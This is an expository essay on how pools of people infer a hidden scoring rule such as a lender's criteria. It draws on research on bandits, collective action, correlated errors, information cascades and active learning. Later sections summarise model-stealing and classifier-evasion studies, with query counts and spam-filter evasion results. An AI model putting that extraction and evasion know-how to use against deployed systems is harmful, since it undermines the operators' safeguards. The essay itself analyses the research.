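People who pool passive observations can exchange everything once at the end, since earlier results would not have changed what anyone did. A group that chooses its tests has more reason to share results along the way. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) works out how much the number of exchanges matters.

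A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, called arms, each with its own unknown payout rate. A player learns about an arm only by pulling it. For loan applicants, the arms could be different ways of presenting the same application, each with its own chance of approval. This is closer to gaming than trying to infer the full rule, because applicants only want to know which version works best, not why.

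In the model, $k$ players each pull one arm at a time and want to agree on the best arm, or on one whose payout rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. At certain moments they can all send each other messages. If they never do, each player takes as long as a lone player would. A majority vote on their separate conclusions doesn't help either, because a player's vote is useful only after she has solved the problem herself.

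With one exchange at the end, Hillel and colleagues get a speed-up of $\sqrt{k}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $n$ arms and at least 36 players, the method works as follows:

1. Each player draws $6n/\sqrt{k}$ arms at random and ignores the rest.
2. She spends half of her pulls on finding the best of those arms.
3. She spends the other half on that one arm, to measure how often it pays.
4. Everyone announces their chosen arm and its average payout. The group drops every arm that $\sqrt{k}$ players or fewer have chosen, and takes the remaining arm with the highest average.

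Each player chooses the best overall arm with probability at least $2/\sqrt{k}$, so on average at least $2\sqrt{k}$ players choose it. That is usually enough for the arm to survive the last step. The group finds the best arm with probability at least two thirds, and can raise that probability by repeating the procedure before the exchange. A hundred players using this procedure are about ten times as fast as one.

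Hillel and colleagues also prove that no method with a single exchange at the end can do better in general. In their hard case, one arm pays slightly more than half the time, another slightly less than half, and the others never pay. A lone player needs roughly $n$ pulls to find the two good arms and roughly another $n$ to tell which is better. Now give each of $k$ players only $n/\sqrt{k}$ pulls. Each has a chance of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of coming across the best arm at all, and at most $n/\sqrt{k}$ pulls to spend on it. Together they pull it about

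$$k \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \times \frac{n}{\sqrt{k}} = n$$

times, which is only just enough. With a smaller budget they pull it too rarely, and longer messages at the end cannot make up for pulls that nobody made. Most of the players spent their time on arms that somebody else already knew to be worthless.

This limit does not apply to every bandit problem. If all the arms are about equally good, even a lone player can't discard any of them early, so players who divide the pulls evenly get a speedup of nearly $k$ from a single exchange of results.

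More frequent exchanges also solve the problem in the hard case. Hillel and colleagues describe a method in which the group drops the clearly inferior arms after each exchange and sets a stricter standard for the next. It achieves the full speed-up of $k$, again ignoring logarithms, with at most $1 + \lceil \log_2(1/\varepsilon) \rceil$ exchanges. Finding an arm within one percentage point of the best therefore takes at most eight exchanges. If the group is limited to $R$ exchanges, the same method gives a speed-up of $\varepsilon^{2/R}k$. For a hundred players and one percentage point, four exchanges give a factor of ten. Two exchanges give no speed-up, so the players would do better to use the simpler method and exchange results once.

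That left open whether a second exchange could beat $\sqrt{k}$. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, showed that it can, with a speed-up of about $K^{(R-1)/R}$ for $K$ players with a fixed amount of time. They count $R$ differently, as the number of working periods, which is one more than the number of exchanges. Ten thousand players are about 100 times as fast as one player with one exchange, about 460 times with two and 1,000 times with three. A speed-up close to $K$ requires at least order $\ln K/\ln\ln K$ periods, which grows very slowly with $K$.

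Tao and colleagues also found that when the two best arms are very close, a group that knows in advance how long it has needs fewer exchanges than one that must continue until it is sure. Applicants with a closing date may therefore need to coordinate less than people who can keep experimenting indefinitely.

### Size, share and separate groups

In the formula, a secret's lifetime depends on the number of people who pool their results, but not on their share of everyone the measurer judges. Two thousand applicants therefore learn as much about a lender with ten million customers as about one with ten thousand. A group's share matters when it wants to change the rule rather than learn it.

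Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, study groups of that kind. A platform trains a classifier on data from $N$ consumers, and $n$ of them agree to alter what they submit so that the classifier learns what they want. The collective seeks to influence the platform's training and does not infer a fixed secret rule, so the results say nothing directly about how long such a rule would last. But the members do pool their data, because they need to estimate how other consumers' data look and whether their plan will work. The margin of error for each estimated frequency is

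$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the risk of exceeding it. The error falls as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many members. At a 5% risk, 2,000 members can estimate a single frequency to within 2.7 percentage points and 200,000 members to within 0.27.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this on invented data about cars. Each car had eighteen features, such as fuel type and safety rating, and a label from "Poor" to "Excellent". The simulated collective targeted SUVs with a particular set of features. In one experiment, it tried to make the platform predict "Poor" for them. With a million consumers, the theory guaranteed a substantial effect only if about 10% of them joined the collective, but in the simulation just under 5% was enough. In another experiment, the collective tried to make the platform predict any label except "Excellent". The guarantee again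 required about 10%, but in the simulation about 3% was enough.

A collective's absolute size mattered as well as its share of consumers. When Gauthier and colleagues compared platforms with 500,000, one million and two million consumers, a collective with the same share could guarantee more on the larger ones, because it had more members and so better estimates. They conclude that large platforms may be more exposed to collectives, though the comparison concerns what a collective can promise its members in advance. Members need no estimates to make the platform predict "Poor", because they just submit as many altered records with that label as they can. They do need estimates to avoid "Excellent", because they must work out which other label would be easiest to establish. The best guarantee came from using about 2,000 members' data to choose that label. With fewer, the choice was erratic,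 and with many more, too little data remained for estimating the chance of success.

The simulation also assumed that members resemble everyone else, but Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who campaign against SUVs probably own fewer of them.

*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to groups that pursue the same aim without sharing their data. If all the groups attach the same label to the same features, their influence adds up as though they were one group, because the platform trains on everyone's data together. If $M$ equal groups target unrelated features, each group's influence is $M$ times smaller, because only its own share of the data contributes. Groups of equal size that attach different labels to the same features cancel each other out.

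Each group relies on its own members' data, so the groups' estimates do not add up in the same way. Battiloro and colleagues simulated four groups together making up 40% of 500,000 people. When the groups agreed on the label and were about equally large, the success that the theory guaranteed averaged 0.97. When one group had nearly all the members, the average fell to 0.25, because the three small groups had too few members to guarantee any success from their own data, even with a large ally.

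People who try to infer a secret rule have only the estimates, so separate groups get no benefit from their combined size. If the lender's 2,000 applicants split into twenty forums of a hundred that never share results, each forum needs at least twenty months to infer the list, while the full pool might have needed one.

### The delay that no pool can remove

As $N$ grows, the formula's lifetime approaches zero. A real secret lasts at least until the measurer returns its first result. Suppose the lender takes two weeks to answer an application. The last answer that the pool needs then arrives two weeks after the last application, so with a delay of $D$ the shortest possible lifetime is

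$$T = D + \frac{B}{N\,r\,I}.$$

Two thousand applicants pooling their results need about 45 days to infer the secret criteria. Doubling the pool reduces this to 29 days, so doubling no longer halves the time. Sixty thousand applicants still need at least 15 days, and ten times as many would save less than one more day.

Parties who choose their tests must wait for the answers from each round before they can plan the next. With the same two-week wait, a lone tester who halves the range ten times needs twenty weeks to find the error-free lender's cut-off. Thirty-one parties need two rounds, or four weeks. A group of 1,023 can test every position at once and finish in two weeks, and a larger group cannot finish any sooner.

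When the measurer announces its decisions can matter more than how long it takes to process an application. If the twenty-feature lender announced all its decisions on one day at the end of the year, its 2,000 applicants would know nothing about the list until that day, when they would receive about twelve times the minimum number of answers.

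## When does a group learn more, or less, than its size suggests?

The lifetime formula treats every result as equally informative, so it predicts the same speed for two thousand similar applicants as for two thousand varied ones. But a varied group can learn things that a single applicant would never learn. A large group can also learn very little if its members make the same errors, copy each other, or have reasons to withhold their results.

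### What variety adds

An applicant whose features never change cannot tell which of them earned her points. If she owns her home and sees the score of someone who rents but is otherwise like her, she learns from the difference how many points she gets for owning.

Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, turned this observation into a model. A lender scores applicants by a weighted sum of their features and hides the weights. Applicants belong to groups, such as circles of friends, and see the features and exact scores of earlier applicants in their own group only. They look for the weights that best fit those scores. If several sets of weights fit equally well, they choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, because they don't want to spend effort on changes that nobody in the group has evidence for. The group's estimate is then

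$$\hat{w}_g = \Pi_g w,$$

where $w$ is the list of true weights and $\Pi_g$ is a projection. It keeps the part of $w$ that lies along the directions that the members' features span, and removes the rest. The proof takes two steps. The projected weights give every member the correct score, so they fit perfectly. Any other weights that fit can differ from them only in directions that affect no member's score, and adding such a difference makes the sum of squares larger. (The model has no base score. If the lender uses one, the directions that count are those in which members differ from each other.)

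Suppose the lender also adds 12 points for savings, on top of the 40 everyone starts with, 15 for a home and 8 for two years in the same job. In one circle of friends, the homeowners are again exactly the people with long-held jobs, and nobody has savings. Their scores show only that the home and the job are worth 23 points together. The smallest weights that fit are 11.5 for the home, 11.5 for the job and zero for savings, which is the projection of (15, 8, 12) onto the one direction in which the friends differ. These weights are too high for the job and too low for savings, which are actually worth more than the job.

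More friends of the same two kinds would not help. But one homeowner with a new job, who scores 55, would correct the estimates of the first two weights, and one person with savings would reveal the third.

Two large groups can also fill each other's gaps. In an example from Bechavod and colleagues, the true weights of three features are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can learn only about the first and third features, the other only about the second and third. Everyone then changes each feature by the weight they estimate for it. The weights reflect real quality, so the changes are improvements rather than gaming, and each group's quality rises by 4/9 + 1/9, or about 0.56. If the groups pooled their results, each would improve by 1. A lender who wants applicants to improve can compensate a little by putting more weight on the third feature, which both groups know about. But the best rule of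 this kind, with no larger weights overall, raises each group's improvement only to 0.58.

Bechavod and colleagues then simulated the effect with two sets of real records, one on credit card clients in Taiwan, with 24 features, and one called Adult, with 14. They fitted a scoring rule to each set and split the people into pairs of groups that might plausibly form separate social circles. They assumed that each group knew the rule only along the five directions that account for most of its members' data. The table shows the gap between the two groups' improvements and the distance between their estimates of the rule. Bechavod and colleagues prove that this distance is the most the gap can be when a given change is equally hard for everyone.

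| Data | Groups compared | Gap in improvement | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Aged 25 or under, over 25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Taiwan | College or graduate school, high school | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Taiwan | Married, not married | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Adult | Aged 35 or under, over 35 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Adult | Western countries, everyone else | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Adult | High school or more, less than high school | 0.20 | 0.77 |

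Groups that face the same rule can end up with very different benefits just because their members vary in different ways. In their simulations, Bechavod and colleagues assigned each group its knowledge, so nobody had to infer anything. They also chose the groups using common-sense ideas about who talks to whom. The figures therefore show how much harm unequal knowledge would do, but not how well real circles of friends work out a rule.

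The model also assumes exact scores. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) considers people who see only a noisy version of the weights. Someone who treats that version as exact spends effort on features that hardly matter. With the three weights above, and a cost equal to half the sum of the squared changes, people who know the rule gain 0.5 on average after costs. The gain falls to zero when the typical error in each weight reaches about 0.58, and beyond that they would do better to change nothing. The group that can change its features most easily may lose the most, because it makes the largest changes. People can reduce the loss by treating the noisy version as weak evidence and staying closer to what they believed before.

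A pool can reduce such errors by averaging many estimates, provided that the errors are not all the same.

### Errors that members share

Suppose $N$ observations each have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is the sum of $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, divided by $N^2$:

$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}.$$

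An average of $n$ independent observations has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent observations that the pool is really worth:

$$n = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that if sources are equally precise and every pair of their errors has the same positive correlation $\rho$, pooling them gives as much information as $n$ independent sources, where $n$ never exceeds $1/\rho$ however large the pool becomes.

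| Observations | Worth at $\rho = 0.01$ | Worth at $\rho = 0.05$ | Worth at $\rho = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

A correlation of 0.05 is too weak for two applicants to notice by comparing their letters, yet it leaves a thousand observations with about as much information as twenty independent ones. A correlation of this size is realistic, since *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to experiments that assign whole classes to a treatment, puts most correlations between members of the same group between 0 and 0.20.

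Recruiting more widely can reduce the information lost to correlated errors. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.05 within each branch of a bank and none between branches. A thousand applicants from one branch then provide about as much information as 20 independent applicants. A thousand from fifty branches, twenty from each, provide about as much as 513.

The formula applies to averages, but a shared error can cancel out when groups are compared. If a strict clerk takes five points off everybody's score, an estimate of the base score from that clerk's decisions alone will be wrong by five points, however many applicants are pooled. But owners and non-owners lose the same five points, so the difference between them still shows how many points owning a home adds. A clerk who is strict only with tenants does more harm, because the clerk's prejudice will look like part of the lender's rule.

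Opinions about a rule tend to have more in common than results do. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, collects earlier findings of correlations between experts' judgements from 0.76 to 0.97 in medicine, economic modelling and sports forecasting. Experts agree partly because they are right about the same things, but they also see the same information and have had similar training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. AI models do too, and the nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Broomell and Budescu also describe Robin Hogarth's earlier result that a new expert adds more to a group by disagreeing with the existing members than by being the most accurate candidate. Applicants who pool theories about the lender instead of letters from it can therefore expect to get the same theory many times.

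### Copying instead of testing

People can also reasonably repeat a theory that their own evidence contradicts, because they have seen others act on it. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of a hundred people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can work out what the first tip was. It cancels her own, so she relies on the initial odds and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip had been, so her choice gives the third person no new information, and he is in the same position as she was. All hundred people eat at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain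 that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, work out how often this goes wrong. Their basic model could apply to borrowers deciding whether to close an old credit card before applying for a loan. Closing it is equally likely to be a good or a bad idea. Each borrower has private evidence that is right with probability $p$, and sees what earlier borrowers did but not why.

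1. The first borrower follows her own evidence.
2. The second infers that evidence from what she did. If his own agrees, he does the same, and if not, he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two did the same thing, the third copies them whatever her own evidence suggests. So does everyone after her, and none of their decisions reveals anything.
4. If the first two did different things, their decisions cancel out and the third starts afresh.

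Bikhchandani and colleagues call the copying in step 3 an informational cascade. The chance that none has started after an even number $n$ of borrowers is $(p-p^2)^{n/2}$. With evidence that is right 70% of the time, that is about one in 2,400 after ten borrowers. In a long queue, the chance of ending in the correct cascade is

$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)},$$

which is about 75%. The queue therefore settles on the wrong answer a quarter of the time, while a borrower who ignored everybody else would be wrong 30% of the time. Thousands of people in a queue do barely better than one person alone. If just 25 of them showed each other their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

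How well a group learns depends on whether people pass on their evidence or only their decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when everyone can see the earlier evidence, a long enough run of contrary evidence overturns a mistaken consensus. A pool that records each applicant's features and result is therefore well protected against cascades, while a forum where people post advice such as "close your old cards first" is much less protected. Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on the evidence of very few people. One published refusal letter that names the closed card as the reason might be enough.

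Even a pool with perfect records can stop learning if its members all act on the same theory. Once everyone closes their old cards before applying, the pool gets no new results from people who kept them, so it can no longer measure how keeping them affects an application. In the terms of Bechavod and colleagues' model, the members no longer differ in that direction. If the lender later changes how it treats old cards, the pool will not find out. Banerjee notes that people who do not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choices. A pool could get a similar benefit by asking some members to apply before they read its advice.

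Experiments on group problem-solving suggest that slower communication can sometimes help in this way. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran sixteen competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on complex statistical modelling problems. They varied each group's communication network so that solutions spread efficiently in some groups and inefficiently in others. Participants adopted a solution only if it was better than the one they had. The groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions.

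An earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, with eight networks, had found the opposite. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* reports simulations that reproduce both findings, depending on how group members copy each other. The type of problem also matters. *Mandevillian intelligence* describes another experiment, in which groups that shared information quickly did best when the problem had a single peak, meaning that every improvement led towards the same best solution. With several peaks, everyone in a group that shares quickly may climb the first one that someone finds.

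A weighted score has only one peak. If savings add twelve points, they add twelve points to every application, so members lose little by sharing that finding immediately. A rule in which features interact can have several peaks. Suppose a lender rewards either a long credit history with many accounts or a short one with a single account, and penalises everything in between. A pool that shares its first success quickly may then perfect one kind of application and never try the other. None of these experiments involved a scoring rule that somebody was trying to keep secret, so we can only guess how well their results apply to one.

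### Who runs the costly trials?

Somebody has to apply with the old card still open and risk being refused. Suppose the trial costs her $30 in fees and damage to her credit record, and the answer is worth $5 to each of the pool's forty members. The pool would gain $200, but she would pay $30 for something worth $5 to her. Every member would rather wait for somebody else to apply, which economists call free riding, so nobody does.

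Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed the problem in *Strategic Experimentation* (1999). Their players repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one of unknown value, and everyone sees everyone's results. Together they try the risky option less than would be best for the group. The shortfall is partly offset because a player may try the risky option now in order to encourage the others to try it if her result is good, which would give her more results to learn from.

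Free riding is mainly a problem for chosen observations. Most people apply for a loan because they want the loan, so their results exist anyway, and reporting them takes a few minutes. A made-up application is useful only for what it reveals. So a pool of volunteers will probably collect plenty of passive observations and too few chosen ones, even though ten chosen tests revealed as much as two thousand passive results in the cut-off example. A pool can avoid this by splitting the cost of the $30 trial among its forty members, who each pay 75 cents and gain more than that from the result.

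### Rivals

Members who would otherwise happily report their results may hesitate if they are competing with each other, because a discovery helps them only while most of their rivals don't have it. The lender described earlier has money for only fifty loans a month. An applicant who discovers that savings are worth twelve points can move some money into a savings account, which may lift her over the cut-off. If she tells the other applicants and they all do the same, the cut-off also rises by twelve points, and the same fifty people get loans as if nobody had known.

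If the lender instead approves everyone who scores above 60 points, another applicant's success doesn't reduce her chances. She can tell everyone about savings, and may get useful information in return.

How much candidates share also depends on the size of the competition. When places are limited, a candidate with ten thousand rivals hardly affects her own chances by telling one friend, and she may value the friendship more. A post on a public forum reaches all ten thousand. People may therefore share freely in small circles but very little in large pools. This limits what they can learn, because each circle has few results and often little variety.

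A rival can also post false results, which does more damage than silence because silence only makes the pool smaller. Once invented observations make up about 4.8% of a pool, no method can guarantee an error of 5% or less. An applicant facing an absolute standard doesn't have a rival's motive to lie.

Ghose and Hausken (2006), in *A Strategic Analysis of Information Sharing Among Cyber Attackers*, model the decision to share among rivals of a different kind. Two hackers attack the same firm, and each tries to capture as much as possible of an asset that the firm is defending. The firm spends effort $t$ on defence, and the hackers spend efforts $T_1$ and $T_2$ on attack. They can also give each other amounts $S_1$ and $S_2$ of information about the firm's weaknesses, and a number $\gamma$ measures how useful that information is. The first hacker's share of the asset is

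$$\frac{T_1 + \gamma S_2}{t + T_1 + T_2 + \gamma S_1 + \gamma S_2}.$$

The information that the first hacker gives away, $S_1$, appears only in the denominator of that hacker's share, so giving it can only reduce the share. The same is true for the second hacker, so neither gives anything.

Ghose and Hausken then suppose that two sets of information are worth more together, because each fills gaps in the other. They add a joint benefit proportional to $S_1 \times S_2$, which the hackers split equally. This creates an equilibrium in which both share a limited amount. With the values used for their graphs and an asset worth 10, each hacker captures 20% of the asset, the same as without sharing. Sharing lets each reduce its own attack effort from 1.6 to about 1.16, which raises its profit from 0.40 to 0.84. The total strength of the attack stays the same, so a firm that hears its attackers are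 cooperating need not expect to lose more of the asset.

The equilibrium is fragile, though. At that point, a hacker gains and loses nothing by sharing slightly more or less, but if the other hacker shared slightly less, the best reply would be to share nothing. If neither shares, neither has a reason to start, because the joint benefit is a product and stays at zero until both contribute. Rivals in this model therefore cooperate only if each expects the other to. The model uses no data on real hackers and leaves out the possibility that one of them lies.

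The reluctance to share comes from competing for a fixed prize. When applicants face an absolute standard instead, one who shares information does not reduce her own chance of approval, so she has no reason to hold back even if she expects nothing in return.

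## How much does analytic skill shorten the life of a secret?

A pool with a better analyst can infer the same rule much faster than another pool of the same size. The secret's shortest possible lifetime is $T = B/(NrI)$, and skill affects its actual lifetime in three ways. An analyst who knows how lenders usually work can rule out most candidate rules before collecting any answers, which reduces $B$. An analyst who can decide which applications to submit can make each answer more informative, which raises $I$. A good analyst also needs few more answers than the minimum, while a poor one may need several times the minimum.

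### Knowing what kind of rule to expect

The lender's list could contain any number of the twenty features, which is why an outsider lacks twenty bits. Now suppose an analyst has worked in banking and knows that such lists always have exactly three features. The number of ways to choose three features out of twenty is

$$\binom{20}{3} = 1{,}140,$$

which is about 10.2 bits. At 0.119 bits per answer, the minimum falls from 168 answers to about 86.

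The number of answers needed for the guarantee falls further. If each feature appears in a random half of applicants, a wrong three-feature list misjudges at least a quarter of them, so it is easier to detect than a wrong list that misjudges only 8.8%. About 480 answers are then enough to identify the exact list at a 30% noise rate and a 5% risk of failure. Without the banker's knowledge, the same formula gives about 2,300 answers.

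That knowledge may be wrong. If five features count and the analyst considers only lists of three, even the best such list wrongly predicts the lender's decision for about 19% of applicants, however many results the pool collects. This does applicants little harm, because anyone who acquires three of the five features has more than half of those that count, so the lender should still approve her.

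Considering several families of rules at once takes few extra answers, and leaving out the right family would be worse. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, uses four families of hidden scoring rules. One adds up weighted features. The others score an input by its weakest feature, by its strongest, or by the first feature in a fixed order of priority that passes its threshold. If the four families are equally large, an analyst who doesn't know which contains the true rule needs only two more bits of information than one who does, or about 17 more answers at the lender's noise rate.

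Prior knowledge may also explain much of researchers' success in copying hidden models. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) discusses striking results, such as a text classifier copied with around two thousand queries, and notes that researchers who study efficient questioning itself report less impressive ones. It attributes the difference to suitable data the attackers already had, which meant that their queries contributed less than they seemed to.

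### What it has cost to copy a model

The 2016 experiments in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* covered more complicated models than the two-class logistic regressions described earlier. The table gives the average number of queries for each type.

| Type of model | With probabilities | With the predicted class only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 |
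| Logistic regression, three or more classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | gives none | 2,050 |

The copies agreed with the originals on at least about 99% of test inputs. Hiding the probabilities made copying 20 to 100 times as expensive but did not prevent it.

The experimenters also copied decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of questions about their features. The attacks used the confidence score that came with each prediction. When the attacker could leave features blank, copying a credit-risk tree with 26 endpoints took 1,150 queries, and copying a tax tree with 318 endpoints took 29,609. The tax tree took 101,057 queries when the attacker had to fill in every feature.

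In these attacks, the experimenters mostly knew what type of model they were copying because the services disclosed it. Where Amazon's documentation left out details, they guessed and checked. An analyst can test many guesses against the same answers, so uncertainty about the type of model mainly adds analysis rather than queries.

Better methods soon reduced some of these query counts. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) copied support vector machines with curved boundaries using 5 to 224 times fewer queries than the 2016 method. The whole improvement came from choosing queries better, since the target was no easier to copy and gave no more informative answers.

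### Choosing what to test

Suppose the pool has narrowed the lender's list down to two possibilities. Both include owning a home and a long-held job, but the third feature is either savings or a car. The lender's answer to a random applicant helps only if she has exactly one of home and job and exactly one of savings and car, which is true of one applicant in four. An application that shows a home and savings but no long-held job and no car always helps. At a 30% noise rate, a majority vote over fifteen such applications picks the right list 95% of the time. A passive pool, which relies on random applicants, would need about sixty answers to get fifteen useful ones.

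The advantage of choosing observations grows with the accuracy the analyst wants. Locating a cut-off to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ passive observations but only $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give similar rates for weighted rules on $d$ features, about $d/\varepsilon$ and $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, if the features follow a well-behaved distribution such as a bell curve. At an error of 0.1%, $1/\varepsilon$ is 1,000 and its base-2 logarithm is about 10. At 20%, they are 5 and about 2.3, so someone who needs only a rough idea of the rule gains much less from choosing.

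Loan applicants can't change their age, but a pool can choose which of its members apply. For example, 2,047 people who know their own scores might want to find an error-free lender's cut-off. If the middle scorer applies first and the pool uses each answer to choose the next applicant, eleven applications give the same information as all 2,047. But if each answer takes two weeks, this takes 22 weeks, while having everyone apply at once takes two. Choosing who applies therefore saves applications but may lengthen the life of the secret. It also can't separate the effects of two features that always occur together in the pool.

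When some answers are randomly wrong, chosen tests require more queries but keep their advantage. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900 queries to copy a weighted rule on 64 features when every answer was right, and 36,546 when 40% were wrong. That is a 41-fold increase, somewhat worse than the 25-fold increase given by $1/(1-2q)^2$, where $q$ is the fraction of wrong answers, but the attack still cost only $3.65 at Amazon's prices.

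Mistakes protect a rule more when they are concentrated near its boundary, because a skilled analyst asks questions there. In an example from *Activized Learning* (2011), the probability of a positive answer rises steadily along a scale instead of jumping at a cut-off. Near the point where it passes 50%, the answers are almost coin tosses. A passive learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ observations, and no method of choosing tests improves on that rate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found something similar when a simulated server drew a slightly different rule for each query. The best methods for choosing queries failed, but a passive method still worked.

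Features the pool can't see also weaken the advantage of choosing tests. Suppose the best rule the analyst can find misjudges a share $\nu$ of applicants. According to bounds that Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote, a passive learner then needs on the order of $d(\nu+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ observations, and in the worst case a learner who chooses tests still needs at least on the order of $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is very small, the second number is smaller by a factor of only about $1/\nu$, or about eight at $\nu = 12\%$. The analyst's outlook is worse when the lender requires every feature to fall within a certain range. *Auditing* (2013) proves that if no such rule fits perfectly, any method of choosing tests will do little better than passive learning on at least some mixes of applicants.

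Choosing tests carefully helps little with some rules, even when the results contain no errors. Suppose a lender rejects only applicants from one postcode out of a thousand. Each test can rule out only one postcode, so an analyst who chooses the tests needs about 500 on average, compared with about 1,000 if they are random. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) generalises this with the star number, which is roughly the number of cases that could each be a separate exception to a rule. Choosing tests clearly helps when the star number is much smaller than $d/\varepsilon$.

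Good tests can be hard to find even when they exist. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, describe a method that needs at most on the order of $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ times as many tests as the best possible method, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate rules. They also prove that doing better in general is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

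### Gaming without knowing the whole rule

Applicants rarely need to know a whole rule. If three features count and the lender approves anyone who has more than half of them, any two of the three are enough. A given pair appears in 18 of the 1,140 possible lists, so an applicant has to narrow the lists by a factor of 63. That takes 6.0 bits instead of 10.2 and lowers the minimum from 86 answers to about 50. An applicant who could change her features freely would need no answers, because she could acquire all twenty.

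In *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), the attacker knows one input that a filter accepts and one that it blocks, and can test any others. The attacker wants an accepted input that differs as little as possible from an ideal one, as measured by a penalty for changing each feature. For a weighted rule whose features can take any value, the smallest penalty comes from changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of penalty.

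Yes-or-no features make a rule harder to learn in full, but it can still be fairly easy to game. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the result is NP-complete. Yet if every change counts equally, a moderate number of tests always finds an accepted input that requires at most twice the minimum number of changes.

They tried this on two common types of weighted spam filter, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features. By the $d/\varepsilon$ rule, learning such a filter to within 5% from passive results would take on the order of six million messages. The simulated spammer had to get only one message through, by adding or disguising words from a list. The table gives the median number of test messages and, in brackets, the median number of words changed.

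| Words the spammer could change | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 (23) | 119,000 (10) |
| 1,000 most common words | 25,000 (34) | 10,000 (12) |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 (31) | 9,000 (12) |

In most successful runs, the spammer made at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and never more than 50% more. The spammer never found a usable starting point in 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other. The shorter lists cut the number of tests by a factor of ten or more but required a few extra changes. Random words worked about as well as common ones, so the spammer benefited from ignoring most of the filter, not from knowing which words mattered. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* also considers spammers who test nothing and just add words typical of legitimate mail.

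*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea to many rules with curved boundaries. For each rule, either the accepted or the refused inputs must form a convex set, meaning that any point on a straight line between two members is also a member. Learning an arbitrary rule of this kind can take a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of features, but finding an accepted input close to the one the evader wants need not take that many.

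If a lender's refused set is convex and the costs of changing different features add up, an applicant can look for the cheapest successful change by testing one feature at a time, ignoring most of the rule. This works because a lender that refuses every $100 change to a single feature also refuses every mixture of those changes that costs $100, since each mixture lies between them. With twenty features and a cheapest successful change that costs between $10 and $10,000, getting within 10% of the minimum takes on the order of a hundred tests. No method can guarantee that accuracy with fewer than twenty. If the cost is instead the straight-line distance between the old features and the new ones, the number of tests grows exponentially again.

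These attackers have an easier time than most real ones. They know all the features, get only correct answers and can test any combination of values, even one that no real case could have. Nelson and colleagues point out that in practice a test has to be a real object, such as an email, and answers may be noisy or only partly visible.

### Language models as analysts

The thousand answers used for crude sorting carried up to 119 bits of evidence about a 20-bit secret, so crude sorting wasted most of it. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of such evidence a language model uses. The researchers showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, examples of how a hidden system behaved and asked it to infer the rule. The systems were short programs, rules about which strings of letters are allowed, and equations that determine which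 of two baskets of goods is worth more. The equations most resemble a lender's score because they contain hidden weights.

Geng and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each candidate rule after every example. With few examples, GPT-4o did better on the programs and strings, possibly because of its prior knowledge of such rules. But its performance peaked at about ten examples, while Bayesian inference kept improving up to a hundred. An analyst with this limitation would learn little more from a pool of two thousand results than from ten.

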